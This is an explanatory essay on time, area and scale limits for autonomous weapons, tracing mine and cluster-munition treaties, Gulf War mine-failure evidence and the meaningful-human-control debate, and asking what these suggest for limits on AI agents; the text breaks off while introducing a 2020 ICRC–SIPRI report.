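# Limits on how long, where and at what scale autonomous weapons may operate, and what they suggest for AI agents

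## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and AI agents: the background

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. That person authorises force without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. People who use AI agents are in a similar but milder position. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions of its own, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. Its user sets the task and finds out later what the agent did.

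Governments have been working on this problem for weapons for more than a century. One of their answers is to set operating limits. These are restrictions that people set before activating a weapon on how long it may run, where, on what scale, against which types of target and in which situations. A 1907 treaty put some rules of this kind on sea mines, and states are still arguing over whether to include such limits in a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. It is a newer question whether the same reasoning suits AI agents, and the answer depends partly on what one wants from a precedent.

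### Activation, sensors and target profiles

The definition of an autonomous weapon above follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that protects victims of armed conflict and works to strengthen the law of war. Its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, describes how such a weapon works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. The weapon strikes when the readings match its target profile, a general pattern such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

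The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980, is one of the simplest cases. According to the US Navy's fact sheet *MK 15*, it automatically searches for anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. Suppose a crew switches it on as the ship enters dangerous waters, and a missile arrives later that day. The crew decided that the gun should shoot down anything that flies at the ship the way a missile does, but they did not decide to shoot down that particular missile, because nobody had launched it when they switched the gun on.

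This ignorance is fairly harmless at sea, partly because few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile. The ICRC also observes that militaries mostly use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. It excepts mines, which armies have used far more loosely. The gun also runs out of ammunition quickly. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a 1,550-round magazine, so continuous fire empties it in about 21 seconds.

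The definition does not depend on technical sophistication. A landmine that explodes when someone steps on it is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, and its target profile consists almost entirely of pressure. Some loitering munitions, armed drones that circle until they find something to attack, also qualify, and neither kind of weapon needs AI.

A drone that flies itself to a target a person has picked does not count as an autonomous weapon, and neither does a missile that only locks on to a target someone defined beforehand. The ICRC's *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, a statement to an early round of diplomatic talks in Geneva, explains that the legal and ethical questions concern autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, so autonomy in movement or navigation is not relevant. The ICRC's position paper also excludes decision support systems, which is software that only advises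 a human, because a person still orders each strike, however many targets the software proposes. In practice, though, someone who approves every suggestion within seconds may add very little judgement. The same problem arises with AI agents that ask their users for permission.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may attack. The argument about operating limits rests mainly on three of its rules.

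Under the rule of distinction, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a warship normally meets that test. A civilian truck requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front meets it only while the army uses it that way. A person's status can also change, sometimes within seconds. For example, a soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds leave him defenceless, gains protection from attack.

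The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander has to make this comparison before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, so a bad outcome does not by itself make the attack unlawful. Both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage depend on time and place. For example, a strike on a radar station beside a market would probably harm more civilians at noon than at three in the morning.

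The rule of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also do everything feasible to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. Because the duty to call off an attack continues while the attack is under way, the ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are never enough on their own.

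These duties fall on people, and a commander cannot pass them to a machine. They also presuppose that somebody can assess a particular target at a particular moment, which the user of an autonomous weapon cannot do. The ICRC says the user must instead assess, at activation, every strike the weapon might make over the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for any changes that a person could reasonably foresee. This seems manageable for a gun defending a ship on the open sea, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it honestly for a weapon that hunts trucks across a province for a week. The ICRC's case for limits on duration, area and scale starts from that difficulty.

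### Where states negotiate

The ICRC can propose rules, but states have to adopt them. States have done most of their negotiating on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately. According to UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, the convention contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in protocols attached to it. There are five so far, on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. Any party may propose another, so rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth.

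States join each protocol separately, so citing one as the world's agreed view can overstate its support. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties to the convention but only 107 to the amended protocol on mines and 99 to the one on unexploded munitions.

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so in practice each of them can block a decision, even on procedural matters. The official UNODA record of one annual conference on the amended mines protocol shows that the parties did not take up the adoption of their agenda because they had no consensus on it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog report that relays the Guardian's coverage, says that an overwhelming majority of states at the CCW's review conference in November 2026 wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding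 treaty on autonomous weapons, but they settled for a weaker mandate. A text that the parties do adopt has the acquiescence of the major military powers, but it is usually weaker as a result.

The CCW's group of governmental experts does the detailed work, and the parties have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. In 2018 and 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which reaffirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Much of the wider debate has been about meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene that they remain responsible for what a system does. Operating limits are one way to make this requirement more specific.

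### A civilian AI agent in late 2026

On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its "dots", always-on agents that take on continuing responsibilities, to ordinary paying ChatGPT subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that now sells for $300 less than the user paid a few weeks ago. The dot finds the lower price, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. When the product first appeared in September, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each dot works from its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps.

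According to the launch entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user decides at the start what goal to give the dot, which apps to connect, and what the dot may do on its own. The entry does not list an end date among these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that further settings for connected apps determine when ChatGPT may read from an account and when it may act there on the user's behalf.

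After that, the dot's freedom varies greatly with the type of action. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help, with read-only access to the user's apps. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information first go through an automatic review, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop the agent, according to Riley. Purchases have the tightest controls. *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the user checks the item, the total and the card each time and confirms with a face scan or a fingerprint.

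So for purchases a dot resembles the advisory software that the ICRC leaves out of its definition, because it proposes and a person decides. It is closer to an autonomous weapon in everything it does between approvals, and so are products where the user has waived approvals. For example, ChatGPT's desktop app has a "full access" setting that lets it edit any file on the computer and run commands over the network without asking. OpenAI warns that this significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks or unexpected behaviour.

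The user also cannot assume that the agent will do the job properly. 凤凰网 also reported results from ShellBench, a test of everyday agents that draws on more than ten million anonymised real interactions. The test included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among others, and the most advanced models tested failed more than a third of the time.

### Duration, area and scale

Of the various operating limits, three translate most directly from weapons to AI agents.

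- **Duration** is how long a system may act without a new human decision. For the ship's gun, that is the time for which the crew leaves it in automatic mode. A dot's duration can be open-ended: Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, and bills keep coming.
- **Area** is where a system may act. For a weapon this is a stretch of ground, sea or airspace. For an AI agent it is the accounts, systems and networks within its reach, so it can grow without anything moving. Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites through a password manager in December, as Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported, and each login a user approves adds to the area.
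- **Scale** is how much a system may do under one authorisation. One counts strikes for a weapon, and actions, copies of the agent or money for an AI agent. Phalanx has a crude scale limit in the size of its magazine.

Duration and area mostly affect the odds of a surprise. If a weapon watches a road for twice as long, or watches two similar roads, roughly twice as many vehicles pass its sensors, and any of them might match the target profile without being a lawful target. The ICRC points out that circumstances are also more likely to change, and to change more, over a larger area or a longer operation. Such changes would undo the judgement the user made when activating the weapon. A cap on scale instead limits how many mistakes can follow the first, without changing the odds of that first mistake.

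The ICRC also wants to restrict the types of target and the situations in which autonomous weapons are used, chiefly to keep the weapons away from civilians. These restrictions are harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent that books travel or answers email is supposed to deal with civilians.

### Three senses of precedent

Calling the weapons rules a precedent for AI agents may mean only that they are a model for drafting. The ICRC uses older treaties this way, treating the rules on mines and cluster munitions as indicative baselines for rules on autonomous weapons, adjusted for how the newer weapons function. A drafter can borrow the structure of a rule even if nobody obeyed it, or of a proposal even if states rejected it.

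A stronger claim is that the rules express an agreed norm among states that nobody should release such a system without limits on what it may do. Support for this claim depends on how many states joined, whether the text binds them, and whether they include the states with the most advanced weapons. Even a solid norm would concern the conduct of war. It would place no duty on a company that sells a shopping agent, although it might well influence the legislators who write that company's rules.

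The third claim, that the rules contain a safeguard shown to work, requires evidence that a limit reduced harm. The ICRC points to the steep fall in mine victims since states adopted the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, and to blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had used them in war. Both bans succeeded, but because they are outright bans, they are poor evidence on whether limits on duration or area work. The ICRC also attributes full compliance with the laser ban partly to the fact that no army had yet fielded the weapon. AI agents are already in use, so limits on them would not have this advantage.

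## 1907 to 2008: time, area and number limits on mines and cluster munitions

States first put a time limit on sea mines at The Hague in 1907. Navies already had contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and a drifting mine could sink a neutral merchant ship as easily as an enemy cruiser. In the preamble to Hague Convention VIII, the governments conceded that banning these mines was impossible as things stood, and they settled for rules that would give peaceful shipping some security in wartime.

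### One hour for a drifting mine

Article 1, in the US State Department's published text, forbids navies from laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". The hour starts when control ends, so a crew may keep a live mine under its control indefinitely. The rule limits how long a mine may stay dangerous with nobody controlling it, which is close to what duration means for autonomous weapons today.

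Anchored mines had no fixed time limit, but governments promised to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time". The mines also had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings, which in effect limited the area where they could operate. If governments stopped watching a minefield, they had to notify shipowners of the danger zone as soon as military needs allowed.

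The convention has several weak points. Article 2 forbids mining an enemy's coast or ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a government could comply by naming a second purpose. Countries whose mines could not yet meet the technical rules only had to convert them as soon as possible. Most seriously, the convention applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it, so the rules bind none of them if even one has not.

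*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a law article, reports that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The one-hour rule is therefore good evidence that diplomats could draft such a limit in 1907, but it provides almost none about whether the limit protected ships.

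### Thirty days, 120 days, or a fence

States set numerical limits on landmines much later, in May 1996, when the parties to the CCW rewrote its protocol on mines as *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, usually called Amended Protocol II. Its strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery. Soldiers who scatter mines this way never walk the ground, so they can only estimate where the mines are.

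Each of these mines must have a mechanism that automatically destroys it. It must also have a back-up, self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because it has irreversibly used up a part it needs, such as its battery. Under the Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one activated mine in a thousand able to function as a mine after 120 days.

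Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard, and all of them activate. Up to 1,000 have not destroyed themselves after 30 days, and up to 10 still work after 120 days. If the full 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable at least 990 (99%) by day 120. The protocol sets no figure for the days in between, so in principle all 1,000 could still be live on day 119.

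Because the limits are percentages, they do not restrict how many mines an army may scatter. An army that scatters a million may leave 1,000 working after four months and still comply. The limits also apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a laboratory can check compliance before any war, and nobody has to count what remains in a particular field afterwards.

Anti-personnel mines laid by hand do not have to meet the same standard. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* summarises the choice as one between mines with both mechanisms and mines in clearly marked and protected minefields. A protected minefield must have a perimeter marked visibly to anyone about to enter, fencing or some equivalent, and soldiers who monitor it to keep civilians out. The army must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties.

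In effect, this limits area instead of duration. A mine with no timer may stay live for decades as long as soldiers guard the fence. The weakness is that an army can lose control of the mined area. If an enemy attack forces the army out, the protocol excuses it from the fencing and clearance rules until it regains control, although the forces that take the ground must maintain the protection as far as feasible.

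In one case, the protocol accepts a short time limit instead of a fence. Mines that throw their fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees may stand unfenced for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out. This rule combines limits on time and place with supervision, and it is probably the nearest thing in the protocol to the limits now under discussion for autonomous weapons.

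The rule for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines is looser and contains no number. They need a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a back-up that stops the mine working once it no longer serves its military purpose. A state that could not immediately meet the 30-day and 120-day figures could also defer complying with them for its existing stock for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force.

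### What a contractor found in Kuwait

The best field evidence on self-destruction comes from the 1991 Gulf War, which predates the protocol. US forces used more of their newer scatterable, self-destructing mines there than in any previous war. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the claims made for those mines with their record. The US services reported using 117,634 mines, all self-destructing. Nearly all were Gators, a mix of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft drop in cluster bombs.

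A mine of this type receives two signals at launch, one physical, such as spin, and one electronic. The electronic signal starts its self-destruct clock. Once the mine has had time to come to rest, it arms and tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% of mines fail the test and blow up at once. The rest stay active until something sets them off or their time runs out. US forces could set the clock to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, all shorter than the later 30-day limit. The mines self-destruct between 80% and 100% of the way through the set period, so a 4-hour minefield begins to destroy itself after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If a mine fails to explode, its battery should die within 120 days.

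The Defense Department put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99%. Its mine programme office had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years and reported that no live mines remained afterwards. If there were no failures in 67,000 independent trials, the true rate of live mines left behind is below about 1 in 22,000 with 95% confidence, at least under proving-ground conditions.

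After the war, Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors and hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of them. CMS reported finding 1,977 unexploded US mines there. GAO calculated that, at the claimed failure rate, all the self-destructing mines US forces used in the war should have left about 12.

The Department of Defense objected that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. Its best example was RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery. CMS counted 746 unexploded RAAM mines, but US forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve this serious discrepancy. It replied that the department had offered no alternative data and had used the same CMS figures in its own study of clearance costs. The department's mine programme manager had also visited the clearance work and judged CMS's recording thorough and accurate.

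Excluding every artillery-delivered mine from the CMS count to avoid the RAAM problem still leaves 1,046 Gators, about 90 times as many as the claimed failure rate predicts for all the Gators dropped in the war. Some department experts suggested that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported. That would lower the failure rate, but it would also mean the army had lost track of where its own minefields were.

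A better defence of the mines is that the 99.99% figure covers only those that should have destroyed themselves, while clearance teams also find mines that never armed. In Gator tests, about 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing did not arm. At that rate, the 27,535 anti-personnel Gators dropped in the war would have left more than 1,300 unarmed mines, more than the 841 that CMS found. The 1996 standard also excludes unarmed mines, because it covers only activated ones.

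Still, anyone who finds a mine in a field cannot tell whether it armed. Former CMS staff told GAO that the mines they found had not self-destructed as designed, and they treated all of these mines as hazardous. They also believed they had seen Gators explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. In one test, an anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

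The other figures GAO collected also vary greatly, partly because they do not all count the same kind of failure.

| Evidence | Mines | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department claim | US self-destructing mines | 0.01% fail to self-destruct |
| Proving-ground tests | Almost 67,000 | No live mines left |
| Army field manual, 1998 | US scatterable mines | 2–5% fail to self-destruct |
| Army study, 2000 | RAAM anti-tank mines | Over 7% duds with short timers, over 10% with long ones |
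| Tests of Volcano, a mine-scattering system | 564 | 66 failures of various kinds |
| CMS clearance in Kuwait | 27,535 anti-personnel Gators dropped in the whole war | 841 duds in one sector, or 3% of the total |

Terrain partly explains why self-destructing mines are less reliable in the field than on the proving ground. According to Army manuals, their reliability falls on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. In Kuwait, Marines found that blowing sand buried surface mines and uncovered buried ones.

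On this evidence, the 10% allowance at 30 days looks achievable for anti-personnel mines, though the Kuwait count is a minimum because it leaves out six sectors and all of Iraq. The 99.99% claim looks far too optimistic for field conditions. The figure of 1 in 1,000 at 120 days is harder to judge, because a count of unexploded mines does not show how many could still function.

A timer also helps only people who know when it started. According to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and during the ground offensive US units manoeuvred through minefields they had not known about. The 1996 protocol addresses this by requiring armies to record the estimated location of remotely delivered mines, their number and type, when they were laid and how long they take to self-destruct.

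### Why most states chose a ban and the United States did not

Campaigners against landmines thought the 1996 limits were far too weak. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the CCW's consensus rule kept the restrictions modest because the states that used mines most would not accept stricter ones. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines wanted a complete ban. The ICRC now treats this move from restrictions to a ban as a lesson for autonomous weapons.

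The 1996 protocol made violations hard to identify, which may be why a ban appealed to so many governments. An anti-personnel mine in a village path might be illegal, or it might be lawful because it was left from a fenced field that the side that laid it had lost in battle. It could also belong to the fraction that was allowed to fail to self-destruct, or to a stockpile covered by the nine-year deferral. An outsider would need to know the mine's type, date and history to tell. Under a total ban, any new use of such a mine by a member state is a violation.

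In October 1996, five months after the CCW parties adopted the protocol, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban. 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty in December 1997. Its members promise not to make, hold, use or pass on anti-personnel mines in any circumstances, with no exception for mines with timers. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten.

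The United States never joined. Its armed forces thought the problem lay with old, long-lived mines and that self-destruct timers would solve it. The older mines were dangerous even to their users. One officer told GAO that a unit had suffered ten casualties from a single type while training in 1990. Under US doctrine, mines served to protect troops, shape the battlefield and reduce the number of soldiers needed. A minefield that self-destructs after four hours can do some of this without blocking the army's own advance the next day. The department's programme office also held that self-destructing mines left no hazardous mines behind, which, if true, would remove much of the humanitarian case against them.

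By 2002 the United States had over 8.8 million self-destructing anti-personnel mines, about half of all its mines. Presidential policy confined its two main long-lived types to Korea. The Ottawa Treaty would have required it to destroy both the self-destructing and the long-lived mines.

Evidence from the Gulf War supported this position rather weakly. Some US commanders were reluctant to use even self-destructing mines on ground their own forces might have to cross. The department also could not show GAO any evidence that the mines had killed an enemy soldier, destroyed a vehicle or slowed a movement. The records were poor, so the mines may well have had unrecorded effects.

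### Withdrawals from the ban, 2025 and 2026

For about 25 years the ban looked secure. Global Rift, drawing on the campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Anti-personnel mines contaminated land in 99 states in 1999 and in 57 by 2024. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the ban, but for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using the mines.

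Five European states then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, Finland in early 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association, in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five gave Russia's growing military threat as their reason for leaving, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, and Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that this gives the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage".

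Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, and military analysts said in 2025 that this could help slow Russian advances. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), written by the campaign's researchers, calls the attempted suspension unlawful under the treaty. Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not allow it.

The treaty still has 162 members, but the states that left now think they may have to fight Russia, and a rule about weapons matters most to states in that position. A country that leaves the ban but belongs to Amended Protocol II is still bound by the protocol's 1996 limits. The 30-day and 120-day figures, which the ban had made almost irrelevant, then matter in practice again.

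### Fewer than ten submunitions

States took a different approach to cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosive submunitions over an area. Some fail to explode and remain dangerous. In the Gulf War, unexploded US cluster submunitions killed or injured 80 US service members, almost as many as the 81 that GAO attributes to landmines. One American rocket carried 644 M77 submunitions, and a Defense Department document put their dud rate in that war at 10% to 20%. At those rates, one rocket would leave between 64 and 129 duds.

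CCW parties negotiated on the problem for nearly seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a text. Other governments had meanwhile concluded a separate treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the weapons but does not count a munition as a cluster munition if it meets five conditions together. Canada restated them in its *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014):

- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
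- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Its design enables each submunition to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The first condition limits scale. Even if submunitions in an exempt weapon failed as often as the M77, nine of them would leave one or two duds. But the cap applies to each munition rather than to the whole attack, so an artillery unit that fires a hundred exempt shells can release up to 900 submunitions without breaking the rule.

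The third condition matters more for autonomous weapons. The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions, which detect a target and then fire at it, among the autonomous weapons already in service. They can be exempt from the cluster munition ban partly because they select their own targets. The drafters evidently thought that a weapon that targets one object is safer than one that scatters explosives over a field. That seems right, but the condition only requires the target to be a single object, which could be a civilian bus.

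### Whom the weapon strikes while active

Engineers can specify a time limit and test it on thousands of mines, but the limit does not control whom a mine harms while it is active. An anti-personnel mine set for four hours will injure a child who steps on it in the second hour as badly as one that stays active for forty years.

Recent casualties illustrate both problems. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84% were civilians, and half of those civilians were children. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Reliable self-destruction would probably have prevented many of the mine injuries there. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, 1,891, and its army and opposition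 forces are still laying mines. Timers would help less in a war like that, because some victims encounter newly laid mines.

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* limits whom a mine strikes mainly by controlling who can reach it, with fences, signs and sentries. That works only where soldiers hold the ground. For mines scattered from aircraft, often onto territory the enemy controls, the protocol requires effective advance warning if the mines may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit".

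## 2012 to 2020: meaningful human control and the first lists of operating limits

By 2012 armies had weapons that searched for their targets, unlike mines, which go off when someone comes near. On 19 November that year, the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets without human involvement. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive that instead allowed such weapons on certain conditions, including that they finish their attacks within the time their commanders intended.

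### Control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a short paper on UK government policy by the British campaign group Article 36. The government had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence note suggested otherwise. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system assessed the legal rules properly.

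Article 36 thought the promise meant little as it stood, because someone always sets a mission's parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It wanted control over each individual attack, with at least three elements. The people responsible need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for selecting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought, which limits scale without setting a number.

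The paper also mentions duration and area as the features that supposedly made existing weapons acceptable. Defenders of ship-mounted anti-missile guns argued that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where and for how long it is on. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set any of this. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer says so.

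The phrase spread quickly, but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, an army could claim control over a weapon system because it can switch the system off, whereas control over individual attacks requires somebody to think about each one.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" did help diplomacy. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote that its "constructive ambiguity" made it easier for states to talk and let them avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons by their lack of such control. A ban built on that definition would be only as clear as the phrase, and the ICRC kept urging states to explain what "meaningful" control requires in practice.

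### Two rival definitions

In a 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three requirements for meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Developers must design and test the weapon, and armies must train its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

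Horowitz and Scharre used ordinary weapons as their baseline. A gun crew firing a shell over a hill cannot see who has just walked into the impact area, yet few people would say the crew has lost control of the gun. A standard of human control that ordinary artillery could not meet would not explain what is special about autonomy.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave a more demanding answer in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They required predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a capacity to intervene in time, and accountability to a certain standard. The main practical difference from Horowitz and Scharre is the capacity to intervene. A well-tested weapon that nobody can recall after launch can meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard if the person who launched it knew enough, but it has trouble meeting Roff and Moyes's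 unless its flight is so short that there is nothing to intervene in.

Moyes also argued that states must not define a single attack too broadly. If everything a weapon does in a month counts as one attack, a commander can exercise "control over individual attacks" with one decision a month. The phrase therefore restricts commanders only if each attack is limited in time and area.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) identifies four elements that most definitions of meaningful human control share: trained and informed operators, a way to intervene and enough time to do so, thorough testing for predictability, and a framework for accountability. It draws on work by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof and on Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), a Swedish defence research report. None of the four elements is a limit on duration,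 area or scale. Those limits came mostly from people who had to write instructions for engineers and commanders.

### The American clause on time and area

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced the 2012 directive. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it avoids the word "control". Testing must give sufficient confidence that weapons will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

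Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to find a radar vehicle in one valley within two hours. If it has found nothing when the time runs out, it must stop searching or request instructions. If the enemy is jamming its radio link, it can't request instructions, so it must stop.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, noted that the original clause covered only time and that the geographic limit was new. He also noted that testing, which once had to "ensure" these results, now only has to "provide sufficient confidence" in them.

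The clause requires the weapon to follow the commander's plan but does not limit the plan itself. A commander who intends a drone to hunt across a province for a week complies if the drone stops when the week ends. The check on such a plan is a separate review, in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from this review, including those that protect crewed ships and bases by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department can waive the review and that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone strikes.

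The directive also excludes mines and autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Its clause on time and area therefore does not apply to military software that picks its own targets on a network, which is probably the weapon most like a civilian AI agent.

The directive is a policy that the department can rewrite without asking Congress or other governments. People still disagree about its definitions and about what "autonomous weapons" means. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July 2026 that the directive's definitions needed an update.

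### Tracking and tracing over a day

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published a more abstract account, which engineers and lawyers have since applied to civilian machines such as driverless cars. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to cases where a machine does part of the work, and set two conditions.

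The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

In a hypothetical case, an officer switches on a launcher at eight in the morning and leaves it running for a day. It covers a valley and targets anything with the shape and heat of one type of armoured vehicle. In the morning, enemy vehicles are advancing through the valley and no civilians are there. The officer has good reason to want the vehicles destroyed, and the launcher destroys them. By four in the afternoon, the enemy has abandoned one vehicle with its engine running, and villagers are stripping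 it for parts. The officer would now hold fire, but the sensor readings still match the target profile, so the launcher fires. The same unchanged machine therefore meets the tracking condition in the morning and fails it in the afternoon.

A weapon that shoots down missiles over open sea might meet the condition all day, because the reasons for shooting down a missile hardly change between morning and afternoon. A time limit reduces the risk that the reasons change without the sensors detecting it, but better sensors could also reduce that risk, so the account does not rule out long-running weapons in principle.

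The tracing condition gives a different result. If the officer has trained on the launcher, understands its target profile and accepts responsibility for it, the condition may well still hold at four o'clock, as it did at eight. It can hold even if the officer has gone off shift and the replacement knows only which light should be green, because it requires only one suitable person. Someone can then be held responsible for the villagers' deaths even though no one was in a position to prevent them.

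The account explains why a time limit might matter but does not help much in choosing one. It contains no measure of how responsive a system must be, and people on the same side may disagree about which reasons are relevant.

### The three families of control measures

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) came much closer to something a military planner could use. The ICRC and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, produced the report jointly, building on a two-day workshop in 2019 where experts worked through fictional but realistic cases on land, at sea and in the air.

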